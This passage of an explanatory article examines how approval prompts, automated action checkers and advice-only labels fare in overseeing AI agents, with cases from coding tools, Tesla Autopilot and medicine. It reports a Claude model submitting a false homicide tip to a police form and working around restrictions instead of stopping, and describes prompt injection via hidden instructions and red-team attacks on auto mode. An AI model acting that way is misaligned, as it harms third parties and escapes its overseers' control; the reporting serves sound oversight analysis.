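To measure *a*, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, so *a* was about 86 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the time when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

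The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but they had less reason to be careful than programmers working on their own projects because they had no code to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and real mistakes are often subtler, so the study could also overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes.

Anthropic's solution was "auto mode", in which a second piece of software, instead of the user, checks each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's environment. It blocked 89 per cent of the commands in the study. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that it would extend this to most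 Claude apps.

The table shows the results of the earlier formula with these rates and the same invented 1 per cent error rate. The results depend on the assumption that each check catches ordinary mistakes as often as it caught the planted commands.

| Who checks each step | Share of wrong steps let through | At least one wrong action in 20 steps | In 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 18% | 87% |
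| The user in the earlier example | 70% | 13% | 75% |
| Anthropic's testers | 86% | 16% | 82% |
| Auto mode | 11% | 2% | 20% |

The automated check is far better than the testers over the same number of steps. But Anthropic also promotes auto mode as a way to leave agents running for hours, and ten times as many steps can cancel the whole improvement. Auto mode over 200 steps, for example, is slightly riskier than the testers over 20.

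Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic used an AI model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests to click "OK" won't make people behave safely and that auto mode is an improvement, but he points out that it still lets through the other 11 per cent. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

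### Permission for many steps at once

Many people avoid approval prompts by giving permission in advance. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent of Claude Code users have at some point switched the prompts off or told the program not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Almost half of command-line users have written a standing rule that approves certain commands, and most of these rules are broad enough to permit nearly anything.

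In Anthropic's earlier study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work between messages from the user.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users had replaced step-by-step approval with active monitoring.

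That is a reasonable way to supervise a programmer's agent, because most changes to code are easy to reverse. It would work less well for the antibiotic program, because a doctor who interrupts after the nurse has given the drug is too late.

Agents may do better to ask for approval only before actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would stop once in every 125 actions on average. People might then read each prompt properly, though somebody would first have to identify the irreversible actions correctly. Some actions are reversible only for a limited time, such as an antibiotic order, which can be cancelled for perhaps an hour.

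### The false murder tip

Broad permission usually comes with a list of exceptions, which can be incomplete. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide, the model filled in the public tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't describe anyone.

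Nobody had approved the tip described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). It explains that the instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

The tip did no known damage, because the website's records marked it as spam and nobody passed it on to investigators. Anthropic did not find it until 28 September, 72 days later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the delay. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them.

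Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts this and similar cases into four categories. Some involved US government websites, and Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In the case of the homicide tip, Anthropic believed the model was producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone.

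An instruction not to do something resembles an advice label, because it describes how the software should behave without limiting what it can do. Anthropic responded with a technical restriction, by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. It also built a tool that blocked all the reported cases in tests. This is encouraging but weak evidence about future cases, because the developers already knew what the tool had to catch. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that studies AI oversight, told reporters that the disclosure showed the need for credible outside verification.

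These cases show that an agent can act on a stranger's website without the stranger or the agent's owner noticing for weeks. They come from one company's tests and internal use, so they can't show how often customers' agents do such things.

### When another program reads the advice

Software can also cause actions without permission to act. Suppose the antibiotic program has read-only access to patient records and displays its recommendation on a screen. The hospital later installs another company's ordering agent, which reads the recommendation and places the order. The first program's label is still accurate, and an outsider who tests its permissions will find that it can't order anything. But the patient receives the drug without a doctor having decided on it.

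Perhaps neither maker has assessed this arrangement. The first assumed that a doctor would read the recommendation, and the second may assume that someone already has. Unless the ordering agent runs its own checks, *a* is 1. An inspector therefore has to trace the output to every program that uses it in order to verify an advice-only restriction.

Agents also read web pages and documents written by outsiders, some of whom may hide instructions in them for the agent to follow. This is called a prompt injection attack, and Willison worries about it more than about accidental damage. A referral letter, for example, could contain a hidden instruction to choose a particular company's drug. If the program only advises, the doctor has a chance to notice an odd choice, but an agent that places orders would send it straight to the pharmacy.

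Defences against these attacks have improved. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while about 6 per cent succeeded against an OpenAI model with a similar automated reviewer. Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a determined attacker would refine them against the current one.

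### Supervised driving

Cars provide the longest record of software that acts while a person is labelled as responsible. Tesla's Autopilot, offered since 2015, steers, accelerates and brakes without asking for approval, and Tesla tells drivers to keep watching the road. The driver has to notice a mistake and correct it within seconds, much as a doctor would if the antibiotic program placed orders while the doctor watched.

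Tesla's marketing gave the opposite impression. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* quotes a 2016 video's claim that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The footage later turned out to be staged. Tesla has since added the word "Supervised" to the name of its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated crashes that happened while Tesla's Autopilot was in use. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit another vehicle or an obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to react. NHTSA concluded in 2024 that Tesla's methods for keeping drivers attentive were too weak for a system that allowed them to do so little. It also warned that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much.

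Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 for a software update that mainly added alerts and checks on the driver's attention. In the order of risk controls that device makers follow, these are protective measures, while preventing the software from engaging on unsuitable roads would have been safe design. After more crashes in updated cars, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate.

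The best-known lawsuit concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured. At 62 mph, a car travels more than 80 metres in three seconds.

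In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer had argued that even the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. *Benavides v. Tesla*, by WSHB, a law firm that represents defendants, calls this the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to how Autopilot operated.

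Tesla blamed the driver, who was overriding the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The jury evidently agreed in large part, since it assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to others. But it held Tesla responsible for the rest, even though the label seems to imply that the maker has no responsibility if the driver is responsible.

The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) describes a brief in which business groups argue that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. WLF's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) describes another brief, whose argument is that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026.

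A Florida bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make driving systems died in committee in March 2026, according to Electrek, a news site that covers electric vehicles. Electrek also reports that NHTSA has stepped up an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas over how their driving system performs in poor visibility.

The crash record is strong evidence that some people stop supervising a system that works most of the time, even when their own lives depend on it. It doesn't show whether supervised driving is safer overall, because Autopilot may have prevented other crashes. Counting those would require comparing similar drivers on similar roads, with and without Autopilot.

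### Two medical products at the boundary

Medical software is approaching the same arrangement more cautiously. UpDoc's cleared product puts a conversational interface on a fixed protocol and works under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics stresses that this isn't an autonomous AI doctor, but UpDoc (2026) describes itself more boldly as a developer of "physician-grade agentic AI".

The fixed protocol makes the product much easier to check. The same facts always lead to the same result, so reviewers can examine every branch in advance. The conversation is harder to test. If the software records a patient's "fifteen units" as "fifty", even a correct protocol will use the wrong number.

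UpDoc announced that ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, chose the company in September 2026 to lead the development of an autonomous clinical AI system.

Software can be called autonomous even when a person has to carry out its recommendations. The MODI app uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor to adjust insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes who inject themselves. Pennic (2026), in *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI*, reports that it is the first app to deliver such adjustments autonomously and directly to these patients. The app doesn't inject the insulin, so in one sense it only gives advice, but it counts as autonomous because no clinician approves the dose first. The patient still has to inject the insulin, but this step provides little check on the dose.

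### Who answers for an agent's acts

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly replied that Moffatt could travel first and claim the discount afterwards. When Moffatt sought the money, Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told a customer, and awarded him about C$650. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had been careless about the accuracy of the chatbot's answers. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but few lawyers would now want to rely on the airline's argument. A California law passed in 2025 also bars a company that developed, modified or used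 an AI system from defending itself against an injury claim by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Contract law settled much of this long before modern AI. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, covers "electronic agents", which are programs that act without a person reviewing each action. Two such programs can make a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. A federal law of 2000 also accepts these contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

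If the hospital's agent orders 10,000 doses of an antibiotic instead of 1,000, the hospital will therefore probably have to pay. It might not have to if the supplier knew, or obviously should have known, that the order was a mistake. The 1999 act lets individuals undo some of their own mistakes when they deal with someone else's program, but it doesn't give that right to a buyer whose own agent gets the number wrong.

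These statutes determine whether the hospital owes the supplier money. Whether the hospital can recover that money from the company that provided the agent depends mainly on their contract. If the contract sets a low cap on the provider's liability and requires the customer to cover claims, as is common in medical AI, the hospital will bear most of the loss.

Advising users to supervise an agent can help its provider in such a dispute. Anthropic could point to its recommendation that people review high-stakes changes themselves. But the same article reports that testers approved 86 per cent of clearly dangerous commands. An injured person's lawyer could cite that figure as evidence that the provider knew how people would behave, and could argue that it should have designed the product with that behaviour in mind.

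### Is an AI that only answers safer?

Researchers have long debated whether to build powerful AI as an agent. Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for "tool AI" in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. A more powerful tool could likewise work out the best course of action, explain it, list the alternatives and leave the decision to the user.

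A tool is attractive because its mistakes have no effect until somebody acts on them. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that Google Maps was a misleading comparison, because most people can judge a driving route but might be unable to tell whether a complicated plan from a very capable AI was good or disastrous. This is the same problem as other recommendations that users cannot review, but with a much larger gap between the adviser and the person advised.

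In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen gave two reasons why tools would lose out to agents. Agents are worth more, because they don't have to wait for a slow and expensive person to approve each step. They also learn better, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

Later developments support the economic argument. Anthropic says that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, although the keenest teams may have adopted it first. Many users had switched off approval prompts before there was a safer alternative. But Branwen is predicting what people will build, not what is safe, so the argument is compatible with Karnofsky's. It also applies less where the law limits who may act. For example, a hospital can't let software prescribe just because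 that would be faster.

In 2025, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the idea of a non-agent. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have two parts, one that generates theories to explain what it observes and one that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts would express their uncertainty as probabilities and have no goals. The proposal also addresses the economic argument, because a Scientist AI could work alongside agents as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if that probability was too high.

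If the Scientist AI were used as a guardrail, though, software would carry out its verdicts immediately, as it does with the check in auto mode, and the AI would no longer be advising a person. Safety would then depend on how accurately it estimated the probability of harm and where somebody set the limit. With a limit of 1 in 1,000 per action, an agent that took 200 independent actions, each just under the limit, would have about an 18 per cent chance of causing harm at least once.
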